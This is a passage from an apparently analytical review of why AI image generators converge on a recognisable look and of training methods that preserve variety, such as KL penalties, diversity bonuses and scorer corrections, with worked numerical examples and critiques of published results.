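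Varghese attributes 54% of the variance in "visual outcomes" to the choice of platform. This figure, η² (eta squared), is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between the platforms' averages. Suppose three platforms each produce two images, with saturation ratings of 5 and 4 for the first platform, 4 and 3 for the second, and 3 and 2 for the third. The overall average is 3.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 5.5. If each rating were replaced by its platform's average, the squared differences would add up to 4, so platform accounts for 4/5.5, or 73%, of the variance.

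The percentage depends heavily on the prompts. If every prompt asks for a similar scene, images from one platform won't vary much, and differences between platforms will make up more of the total variation. The only prompt Varghese quotes describes children chasing butterflies in a field. A mix of portraits, posters and night scenes would probably give a lower percentage.

The ratings also covered anatomical accuracy and technical execution, so some of the 54% may reflect quality instead of style. The paper doesn't report how raters scored the images, how many people took the recognition test or what score guessing would produce. If participants chose among the three platforms, guessing would be right about a third of the time, well below the reported results. The study provides reasonable evidence that these versions looked different, but the 54% isn't a reliable estimate for image generators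 in general.

### The 12 "photo styles"

In December 2025, several news sites reported a study that seemed to show the opposite, that generators all fall back on the same few looks. PetaPixel summarized the finding in its headline, *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025). In *Study finds AI image generators stuck on 12 default styles*, Rilloraza lists studio portraits and product shots among the styles and says results look similar across platforms.

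The original paper, *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), instead tested a loop between SDXL and LLaVA, a model that describes images. SDXL made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in no more than 50 words, and SDXL used that description as its next prompt. The study ran 100 varied starting prompts at each of seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's descriptions, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

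One run started with a prime minister reading strategy documents. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library became more ornate, and the run ended in a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final pictures repeatedly showed lighthouses, cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and similar scenes.

Hintze and colleagues found the 12 groups by comparing the final text descriptions, so the groups mostly reflect what the pictures show rather than their style. The same lighthouse could appear in a glossy photograph or a rough sketch. The number 12 is approximate. When they analysed each randomness setting separately, they usually found 15 to 20 groups, and pooling the runs should not make real groups disappear.

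The loop also exaggerates habits that might be weak in ordinary use. Each description leaves out most of the picture, so SDXL fills in the rest, and LLaVA then describes those details as if someone had asked for them. LLaVA had instructions to use "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured atmospheric scenes. Most users of image generators write a prompt and look at the result, which is only the first step of the loop.

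The study didn't test the effect of preference tuning. It repeated the loop with four generators (SDXL, SSD-1B, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Playground v2) and four captioning models, and the pictures converged again. Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an untuned base model in their experiments, so this kind of convergence can happen without preference tuning.

The choice of generator explained only 0.2% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next, while the choice of captioning model explained 13.6%. The generators may still have looked different, because a change in lighting or skin texture may hardly affect a short description. The experiment didn't include Midjourney, DALL·E or Gemini, so it isn't evidence that the major commercial products share a set of default styles.

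### One look or many?

Holz rejects the idea of a single AI style. In *The robotic school*, he said the look of Midjourney's images had changed radically five times in a year and would keep changing because "people want diversity."

His reply is a good objection to treating the glow of early 2023 as a permanent feature of AI images. But a product could change its look every few months and still give everyone who used it in a particular month much the same look.

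Products can also differ from one another and still share an "AI look". Suppose three products generate images with average colour saturations of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and saturation varies very little within each product. Photographs average 0.40 and vary widely. People could learn to tell the three products apart, and could also tell most generated images from photographs.

Varghese tested one version of each product, so the study can't show whether the products are converging. Researchers could test for convergence by running the same prompts on successive versions of several products and measuring whether the differences between them shrink.

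Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* (2026) that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. They work at Krea, which builds image generators, so they know the technology well. But Krea also markets Krea 2 as a more varied alternative, and the report doesn't measure the convergence.

That convergence could come from training on other generators' pictures. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images biased their model's output, because such images are easier to learn than real ones. They built classifiers to keep them out of pretraining. A company that filters less carefully could pick up another product's look from pictures on the web. Shared public datasets or scorers could have a similar effect, while private data and different choices about taste would make products look less alike.

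### Causes before preference tuning

Some of the look comes from photographs that people already share. According to *The robotic school*, the teal-and-orange coloring reflects a taste that spread from Instagram. Phone cameras made high dynamic range common by merging several exposures of the same scene. A generator that accurately reproduced its training data would show these features too.

Meyer attributes the glow to how generators handle light. Traditional 3D software calculates how light from a particular source falls on an object. An image generator learns from pictures lit from many directions and has no such calculation to keep the shadows consistent. This could explain why Goree's armadillo and its background seem to have different light sources.

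Developers can strengthen these habits when they filter their data. Stable Diffusion's developers filtered theirs with the LAION aesthetic predictor, and Goree considers the resulting dataset one source of the look. Krea's researchers say the predictor favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, according to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*.

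A modest bias in a filter can have a large effect. Suppose 30% of the available pictures have blurred backgrounds, and the filter keeps 10% of those but only 5% of the rest. Pictures with blurred backgrounds would then make up 46% of the training set, before any preference tuning. For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues used aesthetic and quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, because blur and softness can be deliberate.

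Goree also suggests that denoising makes pictures too smooth because the model removes small imperfections in texture as if they were noise. This explanation is probably incomplete, since the network is trained to remove only the added noise and keep the photograph's grain and skin texture. FLUX.1 Krea has the same architecture as FLUX.1-dev, and its developers say it produces more natural textures. Denoising might make smoothness more likely, but it doesn't make a waxy look unavoidable.

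Elcott and Trombley blame aesthetic scoring for the recognizable look. They fine-tuned SDXL on about 1,000 of Lange's photographs using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned model's pictures looked much more like her work but still had extra hands and garbled fingers. This shows that SDXL's usual look is fairly easy to change, but not what caused it, since training on Lange's photographs would pull the model toward her style whatever the cause.

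### Krea's explanation

Krea's researchers blame the look partly on trying to please everyone. In their account of FLUX.1 Krea, pretraining should teach a model as many kinds of images as possible, including bad ones, and later training should narrow its output toward the images its developers want. They call this narrowing "mode collapse" and consider it useful if the developers choose the right target.

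They argue that a mixture of tastes is a poor target. A summary of their post, *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, lists the results as simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and a collapse in the range of colour treatments. Here is how that could happen with invented ratings from two people:

| | Fashion photograph | Minimalist drawing | Soft, symmetrical portrait |
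|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Second person | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The portrait has the highest average, although neither person likes it best, so training on the average would make both people's favourites rarer. This happens only if both people rate the portrait fairly highly. If they both gave it a 5, the other two pictures would have higher averages, and tuning would favour them equally. Krea's explanation therefore depends on bland pictures being many people's second choice, which is plausible but needs testing.

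To avoid the problem, Krea tuned toward a single artistic direction. It started with flux-dev-raw, an early version of FLUX that Black Forest Labs supplied before the usual later training. Krea's team found its images rougher but very diverse, without the typical AI look. They fine-tuned it on hand-picked images and pictures from an earlier Krea model, then ran several rounds of preference tuning with data from annotators who knew the model's weaknesses. According to LoraAI, the team needed fewer than a million examples for this later training.

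FLUX.1 Krea is some of the best public evidence that post-training can determine a product's look. It has the same architecture as FLUX.1-dev, but its images look different. If Krea's description of the raw model is accurate, the waxy look of FLUX.1-dev probably appeared after pretraining. But Krea used both hand-picked images and preference tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

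Tuning a model toward one taste gives it a different house style, which could become just as repetitive. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and says it makes more diverse images, but gives no measurement of diversity. Guo and colleagues found that the model followed many unusual requests better than FLUX.1-dev, but this is evidence about the variety it can produce on request rather than how varied its images are by default.

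According to Krea's newer report, high saturation and texture problems were common during the development of Krea 2, before preference tuning began. Lee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a small set of highly aesthetic images helped correct them. Saturated colour therefore isn't a reliable sign of preference tuning, and training on attractive pictures can reduce saturation if the people choosing the pictures prefer a more natural look.

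There are also good reasons to suspect preference tuning. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the website of the writer Gwern, presents "the Midjourney look" as an effect of preference learning, but without testing Midjourney. Chen and colleagues found uniform styles and widespread overexposure in tuned open models, which shows that the effect is possible. However, their experiments used public scorers, and Midjourney may use different ones.

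### Guidance and rewritten prompts

A product's settings can change its look without further training. Guidance, for example, exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Suppose the prediction for one pixel is 0.50 without the prompt and 0.54 with it. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the SDXL setting in the loop experiment, the result is 0.50 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.80. Repeating this over many steps can produce harsh contrast and oversaturated colours. Midjourney also has a setting for how strongly it applies its own style.

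Training can build the effect of guidance into the model. Lee and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning with guidance turned off, and the unguided images soon resembled guided ones. Turning guidance off in the finished model would therefore not show what its images looked like before tuning.

Prompt rewriting can give images a recognizable look without any change to the image generator. Most people write short prompts, while generators often learn from long captions. Krea 2 therefore uses a language model to add detail to users' prompts. If someone typed "a man in a kitchen", a rewriter might add warm evening light and a blurred background every time. The user would see a consistent style without knowing that it came from the added words.

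Lee and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing when they trained their rewriter to produce better-scoring images. The rewriter could settle on what they call a "house style" that was safe and scored well. They had to reward differences between images throughout training, because variety fell quickly when they made that reward too small.

Goree's point about text also matters here. A short prompt names a subject but usually leaves the lighting, composition and texture open, so the system has to choose them. Even a very detailed prompt may not override those choices, as the pictures in the style of Dorothea Lange suggest.

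### What closed products hide

To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers need to change one at a time. Suppose a product's images have an average saturation of 0.40 after pretraining, 0.45 after fine-tuning on selected images, 0.55 after preference tuning and 0.62 once guidance and prompt rewriting are on. Preference tuning would have added 0.10 of the 0.22 total increase. Someone outside the company would see only the final 0.62, which other combinations of causes could also produce.

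Even the company's own engineers might not be able to give each cause a fixed share of the look. If tuning had taught the model to respond strongly to words such as "vivid", prompt rewriting might add a lot of colour to the tuned model but very little to the pretrained one. The size of each contribution would then depend on the order in which the engineers tested the changes.

Elcott and Trombley note that Midjourney, OpenAI and Google don't give users all the controls available in open models. Outsiders can compare versions, try detailed prompts and measure how often a look appears. But without the earlier checkpoints, they can't tell whether an image is glossy because of the training data, the selected images or the preference data.

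Open models allow better comparisons. Krea has released both a raw version of Krea 2 and a faster, more polished one called Turbo, so anyone can give them the same prompts. The two probably differ in several stages of training, including distillation for speed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. A company with a closed model could provide better evidence without releasing it, by publishing images made from the same prompts and seeds after each stage of training, with guidance fixed and prompt rewriting turned off.

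## Can constraints and better rewards limit the loss during training?

Developers can limit the loss of variety by keeping the tuned generator close to its base model or by changing the reward it trains on. Most of these measures also slow the rise in reward, so a fair test has to compare models of equal quality, but few of the experiments do.

### Stopping early

Variety falls gradually during training, so a developer can save checkpoints and release one from before the images became too alike. This saves computation but gives up any gains from later training. The developer also needs a separate measure of variety, because the training score can keep rising while the images become more alike.

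Early stopping ends training at the same point for every prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* estimated the range of scores for 20 prompts, using 50 images for each, and found that the highest reachable score varied from prompt to prompt. Portraits might therefore start to look alike while landscapes are still improving. Early stopping also leaves the cause of overoptimization in place, as the paper points out, but this matters less to a user, who sees only the released checkpoint.

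### The KL penalty

A KL penalty acts throughout training, but it restrains the noisy early steps least. For one denoising step, it is

(μ_tuned − μ_base)² / (2σ²Δt)

The μs are the centres of the two models' bell curves, and σ²Δt is the noise variance. If tuning shifts the centre by 0.1, the penalty is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 in an early step where σ²Δt is 0.1, and 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 in a later step where σ²Δt is 0.01.

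Even so, the penalty kept the images varied in the *Flow-GRPO* experiment with almost no drop in PickScore, although the weak penalty in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* recovered little of the lost variety.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0. The average LPIPS distance between images was 0.646 for the base model, 0.601 after DDPO and 0.643 after DPOK, which uses nearly the same update as DDPO but adds a KL penalty. DPOK kept nearly all the variety that DDPO lost, at almost the same aesthetic score. But its images had a lower ImageReward score (0.793, against 0.897 for DDPO), and a half-point gain in aesthetic score is a mild test.

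The main objection to the penalty is that it slows learning, and *DiverseGRPO* leaves it out of its baseline for this reason. As the tuned model moves away from a fixed base model, the penalty grows and can dominate the update. Chen and colleagues add that developers have to find its weight by trial and error, and that it makes training more expensive.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) goes further and argues that the penalty mostly changes how long collapse takes. Runs with and without the penalty that reached similar rewards produced images with similar faults, such as recurring styles and colours. This fits the replicator equation, in which stopping early has the same effect as a penalty.

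The two *Flow-GRPO* runs seem to contradict this, since their scores were almost equal but only one collapsed. Random drift among equally good compositions could explain the difference, because without a penalty it can continue after the score levels off. Both claims are based on example images, so a plot of measured variety against reward, with and without the penalty, would be more informative.

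### Constraining only the early steps

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues replace the KL penalty with

(μ_tuned − μ_base)² / 2

and apply it only to the first four denoising steps. A shift of 0.1 now costs 0.005 however noisy the step is, and later steps cost nothing. The model can freely improve texture and detail, but it pays for changing the layout.

Removing the denominator doesn't by itself strengthen the constraint on the early steps, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. In the example above, it reduces the penalty for the early shift from 0.05 to 0.005, so the constraint's strength depends on the weight that the developers give it. The change does guarantee that a shift of a given size no longer gets a smaller penalty at the noisiest steps.

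Training used ten steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and six for FLUX.1-dev, so constraining four steps covered 40% of the process in the first model and two-thirds in the second. Constraining more steps increased variety further, but the gains were limited and it required more computation.

Liu and colleagues' full method scored 14% to 19% higher than Flow-GRPO on DreamSim variety across three tests. That gain reflects both the early constraint and a bonus for rare images. The constraint alone improved the balance between quality and variety, but by less than the combination did. The baseline had no KL penalty, so these results can't show that an early constraint is better than the ordinary penalty.

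### Penalizing only suspicious scores

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that an ordinary KL penalty also penalizes images that really are better. Their method penalizes only the 10% or so of images in each batch with the least trustworthy scores.

The program calculates an uncertainty for each image. It takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training score, then subtracts the average share that it beats on two other scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, an image that beats 90% of the batch on the training score but only 30% and 40% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, which suggests that a flaw in the training scorer inflated its score. Both extra scorers are small, so they add little computation.

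This test can detect overoptimization but not repetition. If all three scorers rate a batch of near-identical portraits highly, the portraits have low uncertainty and the penalty doesn't apply to most of them. *GARDO* therefore also gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

In a toy experiment, He and colleagues trained a small network on a reward with several separate peaks. DDPO barely raised the reward with a strong KL penalty and collapsed with a weak one. Their full method, which includes a selective penalty and extra weight for distinct samples, found every peak, but so did a version without the selective penalty. That penalty may help with quality and speed, but this experiment gives no evidence that it increases variety. He and colleagues also report that the full method produced more varied images without slowing learning.

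*GARDO* also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned one, so that the penalty doesn't hold training back. This weakens the link to the base model. Suppose the penalty applied to every image, and training reached its optimum before each replacement. Each round would multiply an image's probability by e^(r/β) again, so five rounds with β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round with β = 0.02. In the earlier example with three compositions, the output would still be varied after one round, but one composition would make up 99% of it after five.

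### Different training for different steps

Another way to protect the early steps is to leave them out of training. In *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) add noise to a clean image up to an intermediate step and have the generator finish the picture several times. They then apply DDPO only to the steps after that point. The partly noised image already fixes the broad structure, so the reward mainly affects finer features.

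In one experiment, ordinary DDPO raised the average aesthetic score of a generator trained on celebrity portraits from 5.11 to 5.58, but the images clustered around the base model's highest-scoring portrait. Another test began each image with the tuned model and switched to the base model partway through. The tuned model had the most influence in the noisiest steps, which supports protecting those steps.

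Barceló and colleagues report that their method preserved more diversity than DDPO without lowering the average reward. This is the right comparison, but the test was narrow because the generator draws only faces. Training the later steps can also still change the earlier ones, because all the steps share the same weights. Nor will it correct a base model that draws three giraffes when the prompt asks for four.

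Training only on late steps can also make overoptimization worse. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, the SRPO team tuned FLUX.1-dev with PickScore on the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, the last, least noisy quarter, or all of it. For each of 200 prompts, people marked the worst image if it was too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. Training on the least noisy quarter produced clearly more of these faults.

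The two results can both be right. Late-step training doesn't change composition but pushes textures toward those the scorer rates highly, so a generator could keep its varied layouts while every surface turned waxy. The methods also differ, since the SRPO team passed gradients back through the scorer and Barceló and colleagues used a policy gradient.

Yan and colleagues try to avoid both problems with SGPO (stage-guided per-step optimization), which gives each part of the process its own reward:

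- In the early steps, the generator earns reward for moving away from the starting noise, and the preference score plays no part.
- In the middle steps, it earns the preference score, plus a term for large changes in the predicted image that bring it closer to the prompt.
- In the late steps, it loses reward for departing from what the pretrained model would have drawn.

The program sets the boundaries by tracking the noise level and how quickly the predicted image's match to the prompt changes.

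At the matched aesthetic score of about 6.0, SGPO had an LPIPS distance of 0.653, slightly above the base model's. Its ImageReward score rose from 0.916 to 0.998, so by these measures it lost neither variety nor quality. In a separate test with PickScore, the full method was also faster, reaching a score of 22.2 in 6.6 hours, compared with 10.4 hours for the baseline.

The reason variety survived is less clear. The middle-stage term rewards changes between consecutive predictions of the same image, and a generator could earn that reward by making large changes along the same path every time. Protecting the early and late steps may matter more. TDPO also had the lowest LPIPS distance of all the methods in the comparison, 0.517, although its developers had found its images more varied than DDPO's. Such rankings evidently depend on who runs the older methods and how.

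### Combining scorers

A developer can also train on a weighted sum of several scores, which helps when the scorers have opposite biases. In the three-composition example, the rewards were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If a second scorer gave the same compositions 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, they would all average 1.1, and tuning with a KL penalty would leave the base model's proportions unchanged. If the second scorer gave the same scores as the first, the average would equal the original score, and tuning would shift the proportions as much as before.

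When Liang and colleagues trained a generator only on GenEval, it learned to draw the requested objects and leave out the background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. The shortcuts returned with long enough training, so Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early.

Training on several goals together lowers the score on each. With this method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.976 on GenEval and 0.364 on HPS-v2.1 when trained on each separately, but 0.924 and 0.313 when trained on GenEval, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP together. Training on one goal can also lower the score on another. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport*, 400 steps of training on CLIP alone raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and lowered HPS by 2.8%.

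Developers then have to choose the weights, which takes repeated training runs. The paper's alternative is to find, for each prompt, the images that no other image beats on every score, and to train toward those. In principle this could keep several kinds of image, because one might excel at prompt match and another at beauty. But the paper's main measure is how often an image improves on all scores at once (48% of the time with two scorers), and very repetitive images could also do that.

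### Scoring an image against opposite words

SRPO (semantic relative preference optimization) uses one scorer twice. It adds a phrase for a wanted quality to the prompt, such as "Realistic photo", and scores the image. It then scores the same image with a phrase for an unwanted quality, such as "CG Render", and subtracts:

reward = score with the wanted phrase − score with the unwanted phrase

Suppose a natural-looking photograph scores 0.30 and 0.27, while a glossy one scores 0.33 and 0.32. An ordinary scorer uses only the first score, so it ranks the glossy image higher, 0.33 to 0.30. The relative reward subtracts the second score from the first, so it ranks the natural image higher, 0.03 to 0.01. The bonus for gloss raises both of the glossy image's scores, so the subtraction mostly cancels it. A bias that affects only one of the two scores would remain.

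The method also passes gradients through early steps, which ReFL and DRaFT usually avoid. It adds known noise to a finished image, has the network remove a small part, and uses the known noise to recover the rest. It gives less weight to rewards from late steps to limit the texture problems described above.

In the SRPO team's human evaluation of 500 prompts, SRPO raised the share of images rated excellent overall from 5.3% for FLUX.1-dev to 29.4%, while DanceGRPO scored 3.7%. SRPO used 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

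The average HPS-v2.1 score stayed at 0.289. SRPO raises the difference between two scores, not the score itself, so an unchanged average doesn't show that training had no effect. On DivGenBench, the version that Chen and colleagues trained with HPS alone lost only tonal variety. Together, the two papers suggest that training can make people like the images much more without a large loss of requested variety. But they evaluated separately trained models, and the SRPO paper doesn't measure diversity, so nobody has shown both results in the same model.

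SRPO also lets developers choose a bias in place of the accidental one. They can use it to make images brighter or to push them toward comics or concept art. This works best with words that appear often in the scorer's training data, such as "painting". "Cyberpunk" appears less often, and training with it produced grid-like marks.

### Learning a correction to the scorer

Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the HPS score of an overly glossy image. Their method, D²-Align, learns a similar correction instead of relying on a hand-picked word. It changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the scorer.

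In the first stage, the generator stays frozen. If e is the prompt's embedding, training learns a single vector b, for use with all prompts, and builds

e₊ = e + b

e₋ = e − b

ẽ = e₋ + ω·(e₊ − e₋)

The program rescales e₊ and e₋ to length 1 before the last line. It then scores each image against ẽ instead of e and adjusts b over 3,000 steps to raise these scores for the frozen generator's images. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator trains for 20 steps to raise the corrected score.

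Chen and colleagues set ω to 1.5, which makes ẽ equal to e + 2b without the rescaling. For a prompt embedding e = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.2), ẽ is (1, 0.4). Two images with embeddings (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.8 and 0.6 against e. Against ẽ, they score 0.56 and 0.92, so the second image ranks higher.

Chen and colleagues say the vector removes the scorer's bias, but the first stage uses no human judgments to identify which preferences are wrong. It finds a direction that raises the scores of the base model's images. That direction probably points toward features those images share, so the corrected score may work partly by keeping the tuned model close to the base model's look. This would explain why the tuned model drifts less, but it wouldn't fully explain the greater variety, since keeping images close to the average doesn't preserve the differences among them.

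The results on FLUX.1-dev are strong:

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Tonal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| D²-Align, HPS only | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| D²-Align, HPS and CLIP | 0.314 | 0.660 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |
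| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS only | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the learned vector | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

With HPS as the only reward, D²-Align beat the base model on all four measures of variety while raising the HPS score by 0.033, compared with 0.051 for DanceGRPO. Chen and colleagues did not aim to compare the methods at equal reward.

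In the table, D²-Align with HPS alone and Flow-GRPO with HPS and CLIP happen to have the same HPS-v2.1 and GenEval scores, but D²-Align has nearly twice the style coverage and more variety on the other three measures. So, at least in these runs, its advantage doesn't come only from a smaller gain in reward. A better-tuned version of Flow-GRPO might still narrow the gap.

Adding the learned vector to DanceGRPO is a useful test because it leaves the rest of the training unchanged. Variety recovered on every measure, but the gain in HPS shrank from 0.051 to 0.009. An early checkpoint of ordinary DanceGRPO with the same small gain might have been just as varied. However, adding the vector also improved other scores, raising DanceGRPO's aesthetic score from 6.07 to 6.35 and reversing most of the drop in its GenEval score.

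D²-Align's CLIP score rose from 0.315 to 0.323, so some of its improvement over the base model may reflect better prompt-following. Its GenEval accuracy fell slightly, so counting mistakes may also have raised its layout score.

Human raters agreed with the scores. In the DivGenBench user study, D²-Align received the most votes of the five models for variety of style (37%) and tone (34%). In a separate comparison on 100 ordinary prompts, it received 48% of the votes for overall preference.

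The second stage is short, but the correction takes 3,000 steps to learn, and a developer who switches scorers would probably have to train a new correction. The correction also works only with scorers that compare an image with a text embedding, so it can't be used with the LAION aesthetic predictor.

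## Can variety be made part of the training objective?

A KL penalty protects variety only indirectly, by keeping the generator close to its base model. Developers can also reward variety directly, but the reward for each image then has to depend on the other images made from the same prompt. A scorer that rates each image separately can't favor variety, because a mixture of compositions never averages a higher score than the best composition in it. GRPO already generates a group of images for each prompt, so developers can compute the reward by comparing the images in that group.

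### A bonus for rare images

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues add a bonus for images that differ from most of their group. The program measures the DreamSim distance d between every pair of images and converts it into a similarity:

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

With σ = 0.3, two images 0.2 apart have a similarity of 0.80, and two images 0.6 apart have a similarity of 0.14. A method called spectral clustering then uses these similarities to sort the images into clusters. If an image belongs to a cluster of n images out of N, its reward is

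quality score + c·√(N/n)

where c is the weight on the bonus, 0.7 in the main experiments.

Suppose a group of 16 portraits has two clusters, one of 12 frontal views and one of four profiles. The bonus before weighting is √(16/12) ≈ 1.15 for each frontal view and √(16/4) = 2 for each profile. After both are multiplied by 0.7, the difference is 0.59, so a profile gets a higher total reward than a frontal view unless the frontal view's quality score is at least 0.59 higher.

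The bonus shrinks as a cluster grows, which lets the generator keep producing several compositions. If frontal views always scored 0.5 higher than profiles, ordinary reward maximization would eliminate the profiles. With the bonus, the two kinds of portrait earn equal total rewards when about 72% are frontal, so training no longer favors either one. If both scored the same on quality, the split would be even.

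The bonus can only reinforce compositions that the model still produces. In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the model kept producing such views later in training. Liu and colleagues credit the bonus for this.

DiverseGRPO combines the bonus with the constraint on early denoising steps. Its gain of 14% to 19% in DreamSim distance over Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty breaks down as follows:

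| Generator and training scorer | Flow-GRPO | DiverseGRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 19% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 14% |

All four quality scores were also slightly higher in each test, so the extra variety didn't come from a smaller gain in quality.

### DRIFT

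*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces a method called DRIFT, which changes GRPO in three ways:

- For each prompt, the model generates twice as many images as it needs. The program finds the half that most resemble one another and trains only on those.
- During training, the program adds a little random noise to the prompt's embedding, with more noise in the early denoising steps.
- Each image earns a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group, up to a limit of 1.

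The program calculates separate advantages for the quality score and the bonus, then adds them, so a change in the scorer's range doesn't affect the balance between the two.

Liu and colleagues explain that training on similar images preserves variety because these groups contain fewer extreme scores, which would otherwise pull the model strongly toward a few images. Another possible reason is that unusual images with low scores don't enter the update, so training doesn't directly make the model less likely to produce them. In a test with 16 candidates per prompt, training on the selected eight gave a DreamSim distance of 0.582 and a rescaled PickScore of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 for training on all 16. Selecting eight images from 16 made training 28% slower than generating only eight.

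Liu and colleagues compared DRIFT with several other methods, including DiverseGRPO and Nabla-GFlowNet, which tries to sample from the reward-weighted distribution. These are the results for training with PickScore, on 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Method | SD 1.5: DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Reward | SD 3.5: DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Reward |
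|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.751 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.649 | 0.214 | 0.29 |
| GRPO | 0.414 | 0.135 | 0.70 | 0.361 | 0.102 | 0.80 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.472 | 0.139 | 0.67 | 0.394 | 0.112 | 0.81 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.459 | 0.136 | 0.89 | 0.447 | 0.122 | 0.79 |
| GARDO | 0.467 | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.449 | 0.115 | 0.84 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.513 | 0.158 | 0.85 | 0.433 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
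| DRIFT | 0.627 | 0.195 | 0.94 | 0.459 | 0.134 | 0.94 |

DRIFT had the highest reward and the most variety of the tuned models, but it still lost a lot of variety compared with the base model. On the DreamSim measure, it kept 63% of the variety that GRPO lost on the older generator, but only 34% on the newer one.

The table also provides the comparison missing from the DiverseGRPO experiments. In those experiments, DiverseGRPO had about 10% more variety, as measured by DreamSim, than GRPO with a KL penalty, and a higher reward. But that penalty was weak, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

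As in the team's smaller test, GRPO may have been undertrained. The abstract also reports diversity gains of 4% to 81% for DRIFT "at matched alignment", but those percentages come from a table in which DRIFT has much higher rewards than the other methods. Since variety usually falls as reward rises, a matched comparison might favour DRIFT even more.

Most of the benefit may come from the bonus. In a test of the separate parts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the bonus alone raised DreamSim distance by 49.79% and reward by 55.00%. DRIFT shows exactly the same gains over GRPO in the main results for 40 prompts, which suggests that those results came from a version with only the bonus. The full combination reportedly raised DreamSim distance by 84% and reward by 127%, but these figures can't be compared directly with those for the bonus alone because they must use a different baseline. A 127% rise from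 GRPO's main result of 0.593 would give a reward of 1.35, and rewards can't exceed 1.

### Does the bonus leave the optimum unchanged?

Liu and colleagues claim that DRIFT's bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal. A policy is the model's rule for choosing each denoising step. They rely on a result about reward shaping, in which each step earns the change in some quantity d, called a potential:

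γ·d(next state) − d(current state)

The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Here, d measures how different an image is from the others in its group. When the program adds up the discounted rewards over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

γ^T·d(final image) − d(starting noise)

Liu and colleagues set d to zero for the starting noise, so the total bonus depends only on the diversity of the final image.

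Reward shaping leaves the optimum unchanged if the final potential is the same for every outcome. DRIFT's final potential varies between images, so it can change which image gets the higher reward. Suppose image A has a quality score of 1.0 and a diversity score of 0.2, while image B has 0.9 and 0.5. With γ = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on the diversity bonus, A's reward is 1.10 and B's is 1.15, so the bonus reverses their order.

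Appendix A of the paper has a proof of the claim, but the proof doesn't handle the end of denoising. It takes an equation linking the value of each step to the value of the next, then subtracts λ·d from every value, where λ is the weight on the bonus. After the final image there are no more rewards, so the remaining value has to be zero with or without the bonus. Subtracting λ·d makes it −λ·d(final image) instead. That is zero only if d is zero for every final image, in which case the total bonus is zero too. Otherwise, the bonus changes the reward that training maximizes.

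The result also requires a potential that depends only on the current state, but in DRIFT, an image's d changes when the rest of its group changes. DRIFT departs further from the original result by limiting the bonus and normalizing it separately from the quality score.

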